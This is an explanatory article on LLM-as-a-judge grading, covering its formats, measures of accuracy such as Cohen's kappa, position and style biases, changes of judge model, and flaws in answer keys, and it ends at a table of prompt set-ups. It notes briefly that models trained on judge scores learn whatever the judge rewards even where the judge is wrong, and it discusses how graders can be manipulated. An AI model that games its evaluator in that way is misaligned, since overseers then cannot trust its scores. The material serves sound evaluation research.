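# LLM judges: how to make model-based grading transparent, neutral and hard to manipulate

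## What an LLM judge is and what is asked of it

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare texts against stated criteria. The texts are mostly answers written by other language models, and the judge stands in for a human rater, who would cost more and work more slowly. Some developers train a model for judging, but most give a general-purpose model a grading prompt. The prompt contains instructions, the question, and one or two candidate answers to judge. It may also contain a rubric (a written list of criteria, often with points) or a reference answer for comparison. The judge returns a score, a label or a choice, usually with a few sentences of explanation. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) writes this as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where the model P receives the material x joined to a context C, chiefly the prompt, and generates the evaluation E.

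In pointwise judging, the judge scores one answer on its own, for instance from 1 to 10. In pairwise judging, it compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Reference-based judging adds a reference answer to either format. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) proposed these three variants, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a textbook from June 2026, still lists them as the common formats.

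In pairwise judging, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a full comparison of 50 models takes 1,225 verdicts per question, while pointwise judging takes 50. But a single mark may miss a small difference between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected absolute marks to drift more than relative choices when the judge model changes. A forced choice can instead exaggerate a small difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) had two judges grade the same answers in both formats. On a ten-point scale, the average marks for the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet both judges regularly named a winner when asked to choose.

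A reference answer helps most when the judge would otherwise have to work out the correct answer while reading an incorrect one. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, their strongest judge, could solve a simple arithmetic problem when given only the problem, but still got it wrong when grading incorrect answers to it. In 20 trials on math questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times under the ordinary prompt and 6 times when the prompt told it to solve the problem first. The failures fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate session and pasted that solution into the grading prompt as the reference.

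### Where the method came from and where it is in use

Before 2023, automatic grading of free text relied largely on word overlap. BLEU, developed for machine translation, and ROUGE, developed for summarisation, count how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. This works acceptably when good outputs resemble each other. But two good travel essays about Hawaii may share hardly any phrases, and Zheng and colleagues considered overlap measures ineffective for such open-ended questions.

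Models had graded other models before, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) was the first systematic study of the practice. It used two sources of human verdicts. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories from writing to mathematics. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply; it gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month. On MT-Bench, 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared answers from six models. Where both sides named a winner, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4 was attractive as a judge because it matched people about as well as they matched each other, at a fraction of the cost. Later work also reused the study's prompts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*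 (2025) uses the 2023 pairwise prompt almost word for word.

By 2026, LLM judges were used for much more than ranking chatbots. Safety researchers use them as "autograders" for benchmarks that measure whether a model helps with harmful requests. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on such material and found none reliable on every benchmark. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), judges graded chatbot replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Their agreement with a human consensus ranged from 0.56 to 0.75 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Developers also use judges' scores as the reward in training, so a new model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, even where the judge is wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera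 and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented commercial deployments in which a judge checks a running system's output.

The newest use of LLM judges is settling disputes. On a prediction market, people bet on events, and somebody has to rule on what happened before anyone gets paid. In *AI models ‘limit’ human bias in prediction market settlement process*, Bulusu (2026) reports that FalconX, a digital-asset firm, claims an application named Delphi can make these rulings more predictable by reducing the role of human interpretation.

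### One verdict, step by step

The formula E ← P(x ⊕ C) describes a single call to a model. A published score depends on several further choices before and after that call, and an actual case shows where they enter. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 a question about business etiquette in Japan with two answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B, an open model. The prompt asked for an impartial verdict on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, then a short explanation, and at the end a letter in double square brackets: A, B, or C for a tie. With GPT-3.5's answer in first place, GPT-4 called it the more detailed and chose it. The researchers then swapped the two answers. GPT-4 now chose Vicuna's, again as the more detailed. (This is position bias, a tendency to prefer the answer shown in a particular place.)

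Someone first has to decide which questions, or items, to include in the test. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 won 63.8% of its comparisons in mathematics, and Vicuna-13B won 18.0%. On the science and engineering questions, the figures were 52.8% and 47.0%. Without any change to their answers, the two models would therefore be about 46 points apart on a test of only mathematics and about 6 points apart on a test of only science and engineering.

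Yagubyan wrote two grading prompts with the same meaning. One began by asking for "an impartial judge", and the other by asking for a fair and unbiased evaluator who should proceed in steps. Switching prompts changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases (ten questions, each graded by two judges).

*Model.* The two judges in that study, both small OpenAI models, reached the same majority verdict on 22 of 29 questions. The choice of model matters more when the candidates differ in ability. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items labelled by correctness rather than taste, Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, matched the labels 66.7% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, matched them 96.4% of the time.

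A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and software then picks one, a step called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice; at zero the software always takes the most likely candidate. Yagubyan had two judges repeat each comparison 50 times at temperature 1, and on average 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict on their question. For half of the questions the share was no higher than 4% with one judge and 6% with the other, while one reasoning question reached 56%. At temperature 0 the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining disagreement to rounding and batching on the provider's servers, but the trials also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the flips may come from answer order rather than chance. The answers were also deliberately close in quality,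 which makes flips more likely than in everyday use.

A program must then parse the judge's text to find the verdict. If the program looks for a letter in double brackets but the judge has written that the first response is better, it finds nothing. In 2023, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 broke the required format in 1% to 4% of cases. Developers can force the output into a fixed schema, though *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that this can distort what the model would otherwise have produced. Developers also choose how to handle unreadable verdicts, and that choice is seldom visible. In an experiment that Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) describe in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, two judges debated before deciding, and the program recorded every unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A. Even a readable verdict may not match the judge's reasoning. Dev and colleagues dropped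 Claude Sonnet 4.5 from one benchmark because its written reasoning and its score frequently disagreed.

*Aggregation.* At last the verdicts become a number. For the Japan question, Zheng and colleagues had a rule: an answer wins only if it wins in both orders, and anything else is a tie. An operator who ran the comparison once would have entered a win for whichever answer stood first. Ties then need a rule of their own. Many leaderboards fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a score θ<sub>i</sub> such that

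P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ<sub>i</sub> − θ<sub>j</sub>)</sup>).

Suppose one model beats another in 40 comparisons, loses 20 and ties 40. If the operator discards the ties, the first model has won two thirds of the rest, and the scores differ by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, as it in effect does in Chatbot Arena, the first model has won 60%, and the gap shrinks to ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. When the top models are close, a very small change can reorder them. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched the Chatbot Arena data for the most influential votes and found that removing 0.003% of all votes put a different model in first place. Those were human votes, but rankings based on LLM verdicts proved neither more nor less fragile overall.

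### Transparency, neutrality and manipulation resistance

Many choices lie between an answer and its score, so anyone who could lose by the score has reason to ask who made those choices and how. In *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, published by a16z crypto, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall lists four requirements for a mechanism that settles bets: resistance to manipulation, reasonable accuracy, transparency in advance, and credible neutrality. The publisher invests in digital assets and has an interest in seeing such mechanisms adopted, but the list is useful and also applies to benchmarks and training rewards.

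Judging is transparent when the people affected can see beforehand how it will work and can check afterwards that it worked that way. Hall's version of transparency covers only the first condition. A leaderboard that names its judge model fails that condition if the provider can replace the model behind the name without notice. The debate experiment by Yang and colleagues fails the second condition because the program saved neither the raw replies nor a record of which ones it could read. Some pairs of judges changed their decisions so much during the debate that accuracy rose by 0.3, but, as the researchers point out, nobody can now tell how much of the gain came from the debate and how much from the rule for unreadable verdicts.

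Neutrality means that the verdict does not depend on who wrote the answer or who gains from the result. Claude-v1 was not neutral. Given pairs of similar answers under the standard prompt, it favoured the first in 75.0% of cases. When Zheng and colleagues changed the names of the two assistants in the prompt, the figure dropped to 11.2%, and they concluded that the model favoured the name "Assistant A". Hall argues that a language model improves neutrality because it has no financial stake and takes no bribes. That is true, but the person who picks the model and writes the prompt may have a stake, and a biased model can change who gets paid even though it gains nothing itself.

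Manipulation resistance means that a party who wants a certain verdict cannot easily get it except through a better answer or true facts. Hall recalls a betting contract on territorial control in Ukraine that was to pay out according to one online map, which someone allegedly edited to influence the result. An LLM judge instructed to consult only that map would have ruled from the edited version, even if no one could tamper with its weights or prompt.

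Transparency, neutrality and resistance to manipulation are worth little without accuracy. A judge that chose between two answers by tossing a fair coin in public would have all three. Everyone would know the procedure in advance and could watch it, and the result wouldn't depend on who wrote the answers, who had bet on them or how flattering they were. But when one answer was better, the judge would pick it only half the time, so its verdicts wouldn't measure quality.

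An accurate judge is not necessarily transparent, neutral or hard to manipulate. Suppose a company grades job applicants' essays with an LLM judge and a secret rubric, and the verdicts match those of an expert panel 95 times in 100. Applicants cannot find out beforehand what counts, and a rejected applicant cannot check afterwards whether the company applied the same rubric to everyone or whether her rejection was a mistake. Publishing the rubric would make the grading more transparent, but some applicants would learn to satisfy its wording without writing a better essay, so the judge may become easier to manipulate.

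## How to tell whether a judge is accurate

The essay grader in that example matched its expert panel 95 times in 100. How good that is depends on how many essays the panel passed. If the panel passed 90 of the 100, a program that passes all essays without reading them would match the panel 90 times.

### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

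κ = (p<sub>o</sub> − p<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>e</sub>).

Here p<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in its usual proportions. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on every item and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Suppose that, out of 100 essays, the panel passes 90 and the judge passes 93, with 89 passed by both and 6 rejected by both. Observed agreement is 0.95. By chance, both would pass 0.90 × 0.93 = 0.837 of the essays and both would reject 0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007, so p<sub>e</sub> is 0.844 and κ = (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.68. The judge passed 4 of the 10 essays that the panel rejected, which you can't tell from the 95% agreement. A program that passes everything gets a kappa of 0. If the panel and the judge had each passed half the essays,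 the same 95% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.90, so comparing kappas from tests with different mixes of labels is risky.

Kappa also doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes are mostly wrong passes or wrong fails. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that do legal research, compared several candidate judges with human experts. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.726 and GPT-5.4 had 0.715, but Gemini made more than three wrong fails for every wrong pass, while GPT-5.4 made about 1.3. Its developers chose GPT-5.4 because an answer has to meet every criterion in its rubric, so one wrong fail is enough to fail a correct answer. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of criteria, independently of each other, a flawless answer with ten criteria passes only about 60% of the time.

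### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In March and April 2026, Norman and colleagues ran 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgements. They used 2,391 comparisons with human votes from MT-Bench, which test whether a judge shares people's preferences, and JudgeBench's 350 items labelled by correctness. They also used 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, in which one answer is labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". They shuffled the order of the answers in these pairs because the usual RewardBench software always puts the chosen answer first. When the reference label never varies, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so every judge gets a kappa of 0.

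These are the results for five of the judges, as raw agreement, kappa and rank by kappa:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 / 0.511 (1st) | 0.964 / 0.841 (2nd) | 0.956 / 0.898 (1st) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.848 / 0.489 (2nd) | 0.956 / 0.875 (1st) | 0.943 / 0.879 (4th) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.841 / 0.465 (5th) | 0.664 / 0.283 (20th) | 0.892 / 0.769 (17th) |
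| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.828 / 0.430 (17th) | 0.868 / 0.715 (5th) | 0.920 / 0.834 (10th) |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.810 / 0.406 (18th) | 0.645 / 0.289 (19th) | 0.829 / 0.616 (21st) |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge, and by 38.6 on average. The average gap was 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench.

Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places between MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and 11 of the 21 judges moved by at least four places between some pair of benchmarks. Part of this movement is noise. On MT-Bench, all the kappas lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and the judges from 6th to 17th place are only 0.031 apart. With 2,391 items, the sampling error on each kappa is roughly 0.016, so the order of those judges means little. The JudgeBench kappas range more widely, from 0.271 to 0.875, and sampling error doesn't explain Llama's poor result there. A judge can evidently share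 people's preferences between answers and still be bad at recognizing which answer is correct.

The researchers also had 17 of the judges repeat their verdicts three to five times at temperature 0. They measured test-retest reliability, or how consistently a judge gives the same verdict on the same item, with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that can handle more than two sets of ratings. The average was 0.944 on MT-Bench. Qwen 3 8B had the highest value, 0.992, although it was close to the bottom on JudgeBench and had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and the second-strongest position bias. A judge can be both consistent and biased, since one that always picked the first answer would repeat itself perfectly.

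From these results Norman and colleagues drew a five-step protocol for checking a judge before use:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure.
2. Show each pair in both orders, and report how far the first position's share of wins departs from one half.
3. Repeat the judging at least three times at temperature 0, with stored replies switched off so that the model really answers again.
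4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The steps require few resources and are worth following. The cut-offs in the fifth step are conventions, and a judge that barely meets them can still favour the first answer 59% of the time. The protocol also relies on public benchmarks, and the judges' rankings differed widely across even these three general ones, so someone who wants to grade medical advice will also need labelled medical answers.

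### Where the gap comes from

Norman and colleagues put the large gap on MT-Bench down to chance agreement. With three balanced labels (first answer better, second better, tie), two raters would agree by luck about a third of the time. Raw agreement of 0.80 to 0.85, they write, then corresponds to a kappa near 0.48. The arithmetic does not bear this out:

(0.85 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.775.

To get from 0.85 down to 0.48, chance agreement would have to be about 0.71, far above what three balanced labels produce.

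The missing part comes from comparisons that the human called a tie, which the study's raw agreement leaves out and its kappa includes. Counts in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) suggest that about 23% of the human votes on MT-Bench are ties. A judge that never declares a tie and matches 85% of the non-tie votes would agree with the humans on 0.77 × 0.85 = 65% of all votes. Chance agreement would be 38.5%, because the humans choose each side in 38.5% of cases and the judge always chooses a side. That gives a kappa of 0.44, well inside the range that Norman and colleagues measured. Of the 41 points between 0.85 and 0.44, about 20 come from the ties and 21 from the correction for chance.

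The 2023 study of MT-Bench supports the same conclusion. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the human raters 85% of the time when ties were left out, but only 66% when they were included. If chance agreement is a third, 66% gives a kappa of 0.49. Ties then account for 19 of the 36 points between the 85% agreement and that kappa. Both calculations are approximations, because the first assumes a simplified judge and the second counts verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties. In both, however, about half the gap is not due to chance.

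So despite the low kappas, the judges are fairly good at picking the winner when there is one, but bad at recognizing ties. Where the human named a winner, the judges agreed 85% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0.70 because chance agreement between two balanced choices is 50%. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 could declare ties, including ties between two poor answers, but did so on only 4.25% of single-turn questions. Some of these unwarranted wins cancel out on a leaderboard, but in training they reward a model for differences that people did not see.

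On the other two benchmarks, JudgeBench and RewardBench, the gap between raw agreement and kappa comes mostly from the judges' errors. When two labels are equally common, kappa is 2p<sub>o</sub> − 1, where p<sub>o</sub> is raw agreement, so the gap is 1 − p<sub>o</sub>, the judge's error rate. The 21 judges got on average 21% of the labels wrong on JudgeBench and 9% on RewardBench, close to the gaps of 24 and 10 points. The gap is smaller on RewardBench mainly because the judges made fewer mistakes there.

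### Newer judges and the people they are compared with

Norman and colleagues suppressed the models' reasoning, the long working-out that many recent models produce before answering, to compare judges on equal terms and to leave enough space for the verdict. The suppression was uneven, since GPT-5.4 ran with no reasoning while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept a small budget of 128 tokens (word fragments). With reasoning on, these models may give better verdicts than the study reports, particularly on mathematics and code.

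Two tests of later models suggest that judges can now come close to people on questions with fairly definite answers. *SkillForgeBench* (2026), which checks whether agents follow written procedures, used GPT-5.5 at "xhigh" reasoning effort as its judge. Over 941 decisions, the judge differed from the human verdict on 3.6%, and two runs of the judge differed from each other on 3.3%. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort factual answers into three classes. It matched the human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers, with kappas from 0.815 to 0.877. It scored all four models slightly too high, by 1.4 points on average, but ranked them in the same order as the humans did. Neither test compared the judge with and without reasoning, so the good results may be due as much to the kind of question as to the newer model.

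Where the criteria are matters of opinion, newer judges have done much worse. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on three collections of software texts that people had rated. On one task, rating how adequately a short summary describes a piece of Java code, agreement with the human ratings, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.59 for Opus 4.8, 0.52 for GPT-5.5 and 0.49 for Gemini. GPT-4-turbo, a much older model, had reached 0.58, and a human rater reached 0.84. The newer judges used prompts from the earlier studies, in the configurations that had worked best there, which may favour the older models. But the shortfall was just as clear on summaries that all three human raters had scored the same.

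The figure of 0.84 comes from a careful measure of how well a human would do. Researchers commonly combine several ratings into one label, such as the median, and compare the judge's agreement with that label to individual raters' agreement with one another. This comparison favors the judge, because a median evens out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than a single person. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and compared that rater with the median of the others. In one task, six people had rated how well commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to a change in code, explained the reason for the change. GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.75 and the raters' agreement with each other was 0.69, so GPT-4 appeared to beat the humans. But a held-out rater's agreement with the median of the others was 0.78, which is higher than GPT-4's score.

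*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) still uses the comparison that favors the judge. It reports that its judges agreed with the annotators' majority vote more closely than pairs of annotators agreed with each other. This is weak evidence that a judge is better than an annotator, because there were only 30 questions and only the judges were compared with the majority vote.

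A judge can also look more accurate than it is when it is tested only on items that human raters dispute. GPT-4-turbo seemed to do far better than any human on code summaries where the human raters disagreed. But when He and colleagues put a human in the judge's place and used the other two raters to pick out the disputed summaries, that human outscored the other two by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo outscored them by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same summaries. Selecting items because two raters disagree guarantees low agreement between those two, so a third rater, human or model, looks good beside them.

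When a judge scores below a proper human baseline, the gap shows how much it could improve. Yang and colleagues found human agreement (kappa) of 0.920 on PandaLM, a set of general pairwise comparisons, and 0.753 for their best judge. On Judge's Verdict, a set of graded answers to technical questions, the human kappa was only 0.562 and the best judge's was 0.620. Because human agreement is so low on that set, much of what looks like judge error there may be disagreement among people.

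### When the label is the problem

On MT-Bench, two human raters cast the same vote 63% of the time with ties included. When six raters scored how well commit messages described the change, all six gave the same score in only 8.5% of cases. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which more raters or better instructions would reduce. But careful raters can also disagree, because a reply may be helpful to a beginner and tedious to an expert, and a joke may be rude in one reading and harmless in another.

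If a rating form allows only one choice, people who think more than one rating is correct have to pick one, and some will pick differently from others who hold the same view. A judge can then lose marks for a defensible rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) studied items with more than one correct rating. The judge selected by the usual validation methods performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that accounted for multiple correct ratings. Validation against a single forced label can therefore lead to choosing a worse judge, as well as understating every judge's accuracy.

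Even when a question has a single right answer, the answer key may be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems, with solutions, from theoretical physicists. GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to fail several of them. When the researchers went back to the physicists, the physicists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each case the model's answer matched the corrected one. Its final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers had decided against using an LLM judge, which they saw as an extra source of error, and had rewritten the problems so that a program could check numerical answers, but this did not protect them from mistakes in the key.

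In the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, faulty questions led to far more rejected answers than faulty grading did. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) examined 98 questions on which the grader had rejected the model's answer. It attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the benchmark, 8 to the model and 4 to the grader. Removing the 86 questions raised the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. The corrected score is probably slightly too high, because the audit covered only rejected answers and would have missed faulty questions on which the model happened to match the answer key. The paper also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter physics.

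Errors in the answer key limit what any test of judges can show. If 5% of the labels in a two-way test are wrong, a flawless judge scores 95%. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the key, scores 90.5%, because it matches the key when both are right (0.95 × 0.95 of cases) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.05). A judge that has learned the key's mistakes, perhaps because the benchmark was in its training data, can score higher than the flawless one. When the best judges reach 96% on JudgeBench, someone should reread the 4% marked wrong before concluding anything from a difference of one or two points.

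### Does the judge respond to quality?

Even a judge that matches correct labels may do so for the wrong reasons. Construct validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues applied this idea to LLM judges and began with the labels. They trained simple programs to predict the labels using only surface features of the two answers, such as length, punctuation and formatting. The programs predicted 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench, where guessing would give 50%, and 62.4% of the labels on RewardBench. RewardBench's builders had tried to keep the chosen answers from being the longer ones but overcorrected, so always picking the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

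A program that doesn't understand the answers could therefore achieve part of an 85% agreement with the votes on MT-Bench. A high agreement score on such a benchmark is weak evidence that the judge assessed the answers on their content. The human raters didn't necessarily vote for length, since better answers may tend to be longer because they contain more. Chen and colleagues accept that their data cannot establish why surface features predict the votes so well.

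To test that directly, the researchers edited texts. Call J(x) the judge's verdict on a text x, and J(Tx) its verdict after an edit T. They measured two probabilities:

S = P[J(x) = J(Tx)] for edits that leave the relevant quality alone,

R = P[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)] for edits that change it.

A good judge needs both S and R to be high, and neither guarantees the other. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Test-retest reliability doesn't help here, because a judge that always gives the same verdict passes that test too.

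The judges assessed whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. For example, in the sentence "The drug may ease pain in adults," changing "adults" to "patients of all ages" widens the claim, and changing "may ease" to "eases" strengthens it. One model wrote such edits, a model from another family checked them, and three people confirmed that 246 of 288 edited sentences claimed more than the originals. For comparison, the researchers used 96 edits to formatting, tone or word order that the annotators agreed had not changed the substance. Each of the seven judges then graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers set the cut-off between verdicts so that every judge kept the same verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

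On average the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits and changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Claude Haiku 4.5 did best, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout worst, at 9.3%. The judges detected edits that widened a claim more often than edits that strengthened one (38.3% against 26.2%), and they usually missed the removal of a hedge such as "may".

All seven judges were small or inexpensive models, so stronger ones may well do better, and overstated claims are only one of many things a judge might have to notice. The cut-off also matters, because a very steady judge has to ignore small movements in its own grades, and some of those movements will be responses to real changes. Larger changes are easier to catch. Dev and colleagues edited 16 records of AI agents at work so that the agent broke a rule in the rubric. Three judges gave the expected verdict on 14 of them,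 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 11. With only 16 records, that difference could be luck, but even the better judges missed some of the violations. Anyone about to rely on a judge can run a similar test in an afternoon by taking answers the judge has passed, adding one important flaw to each, and counting how many still pass.

### Replacing one judge with another

Providers retire models, and operators switch to newer or cheaper ones. Yang and colleagues studied how such changes affect a judge's accuracy, using four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of the commercial model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7. They compared each judge with the next on the same items and corrected for the number of tests. Only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a clear gain, and only on two test sets. Accuracy rose from 46% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs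 built to mislead judges, and also rose on a sample of votes from Chatbot Arena. Accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next.

Larger models were not always more accurate, either. From the smallest to the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 46% to 68% on LLMBar, but fell from 78% to 77% on PandaLM and from 60% to 53% on the 200 items of Judge's Verdict. When the researchers added two models from other companies, no judge was the most accurate on every dataset. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar and Judge's Verdict, MiniMax-M2.7 on PandaLM, and mimo-v2-pro on the Arena votes. An operator who picks a new judge by its overall reputation may therefore get one that is worse at their particular task.

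Two judges that are each right on 90% of two-way items can disagree with each other on as many as 20%, if they err on different ones. Such disagreements can change published scores, as in *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether AI agents abstain from acting when they should. Its regular judge, GPT-5.4, matched the majority of human annotators on 97.1% of 277 responses. Two other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5, judged about 520 responses from each of three agents again, with the same prompt. Their verdicts agreed with GPT-5.4's on 92% to 97% of the responses. The score of one agent, GPT-5.5, was 52.6% under the regular judge, 51.2% under Haiku and 55.2% under GLM-5, and the top two agents changed places when Haiku was the judge.

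Those two had been in a statistical tie, so neither order was very reliable. The four-point gap between GPT-5.5's lowest and highest scores shows a more general problem. If a company had reported its agent's score under Haiku and a year later under GLM-5, the agent would have appeared to improve by four points without having changed. Anyone who replaces a judge should have the new one grade the old answers too, and publish both sets of scores.

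## How answer order, length, style and prompt wording change verdicts

The same judge may change its verdict when an answer moves from first place to second or its paragraphs become bullet points, even though neither change affects the answer's quality. To measure such effects, researchers change one feature, keep everything else the same, and have the judge decide again.

### The order of the answers

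Showing a judge the same pair of answers in both orders tests whether order affects its verdicts. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes after the swap, and position bias is |P(first answer wins) − 0.5|. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues measured position biases from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. A bias of 0.192 means that answers in one position win 69% of the time. Among models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a bias of 0.004, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.038 and GPT-5.4 0.083.

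A judge can flip many verdicts when the answers swap places and still have a small position bias, because flips towards the first position cancel out flips towards the second. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020 but flipped 18.1% of its verdicts. The average flip rate for 17 judges was 9.9% on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder. Llama 3.3 70B's rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped on only about 2% of JudgeBench items, a lower rate than on MT-Bench. They also got about 96% of those items right, and order has little effect when a judge can tell which answer is correct.

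Part of the 9.9% flip rate is noise rather than an effect of answer order. Even when the order stayed the same, a single run differed from the judge's own majority verdict on about 3% of MT-Bench items.

Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in LLMBar, a set of pairs built to mislead judges. Qwen3-1.7B, their smallest model, changed its verdict on 32.0% of pairs, and the four MiniMax releases changed theirs on 11.7% to 14.7%. The more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, but the newest MiniMax release, M2.7, had the highest rate in its family.

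Tests of position bias are a better guide when the two answers differ, because a judge shown identical answers only has to notice that they are the same and declare a tie. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) showed five judges two identical answers and called position bias negligible, since none favoured either position by more than 0.04 (here the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second). Gemini 2.5 Flash was one of the five, but its position bias in the study by Norman and colleagues was 0.125.

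Answer order affects verdicts more when there are more answers to choose from. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six judges from 2024 and found that, when three or four answers were reordered, most of the judges picked the same one less than half the time.

### Counting a flip as a tie

The usual remedy is to run the comparison in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict, as Zheng and colleagues did with the Japan question. Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on a mountain 3,000 metres high. Answer X correctly gives about 90 °C, and answer Y gives 100 °C. If the judge picks whichever answer comes first, it prefers X in one order and Y in the other. The rule then records a tie, so the order no longer decides the result.

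The tie is still wrong, because X is correct. The swap shows that the judge couldn't tell the two answers apart, but not which one is better. It also doesn't correct other biases. If Y had a neat heading and the judge preferred it for that reason in both orders, the verdicts would agree on the wrong answer.

Judging each pair of answers in both orders, and calling it a tie when the verdicts differ, gives the same average leaderboard result as choosing the order at random. Say a judge compares 100 pairs of answers from models X and Y. It picks X in both orders on 70 pairs, Y in both orders on 10, and whichever answer comes first on the other 20. X wins 90 comparisons if its answers always come first and 70 if they always come second. If a tie counts as half a win, X gets 80. A random order for each pair would also give X 80 wins on average, with half as many calls to the judge but more noise.

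If the reference labels contain no ties, counting a flip as a tie makes the judge look less accurate. When the judge flips, one of its two verdicts is right. A single call in random order would get half of these cases right on average, but the tie rule gets none right, so measured accuracy falls by about half the flip rate. Soumik's results show both the rule's benefit and its drawback. He compared nine set-ups, including a plain prompt, a rubric and several kinds of ensemble. Four of them are below, with the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels on 400 MT-Bench pairs and then on 200 LLMBar pairs. "Combined" means a swap with a prompt that asks for both step-by-step reasoning and rubric scores.

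| Judge | Plain prompt | Swap, flip = tie | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 / 83.5 | 66.7 / 76.0 | 66.2 / 83.5 | 65.5 / 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0 / 74.0 | 58.8 / 70.0 | 65.2 / 87.0 | 69.5 / 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0 / 73.4 | 66.5 / 62.3 | 65.4 / 76.4 | 65.7 / 65.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0 / 66.5 | 68.0 / 60.0 | 66.0 / 70.5 | 69.5 / 53.5 |
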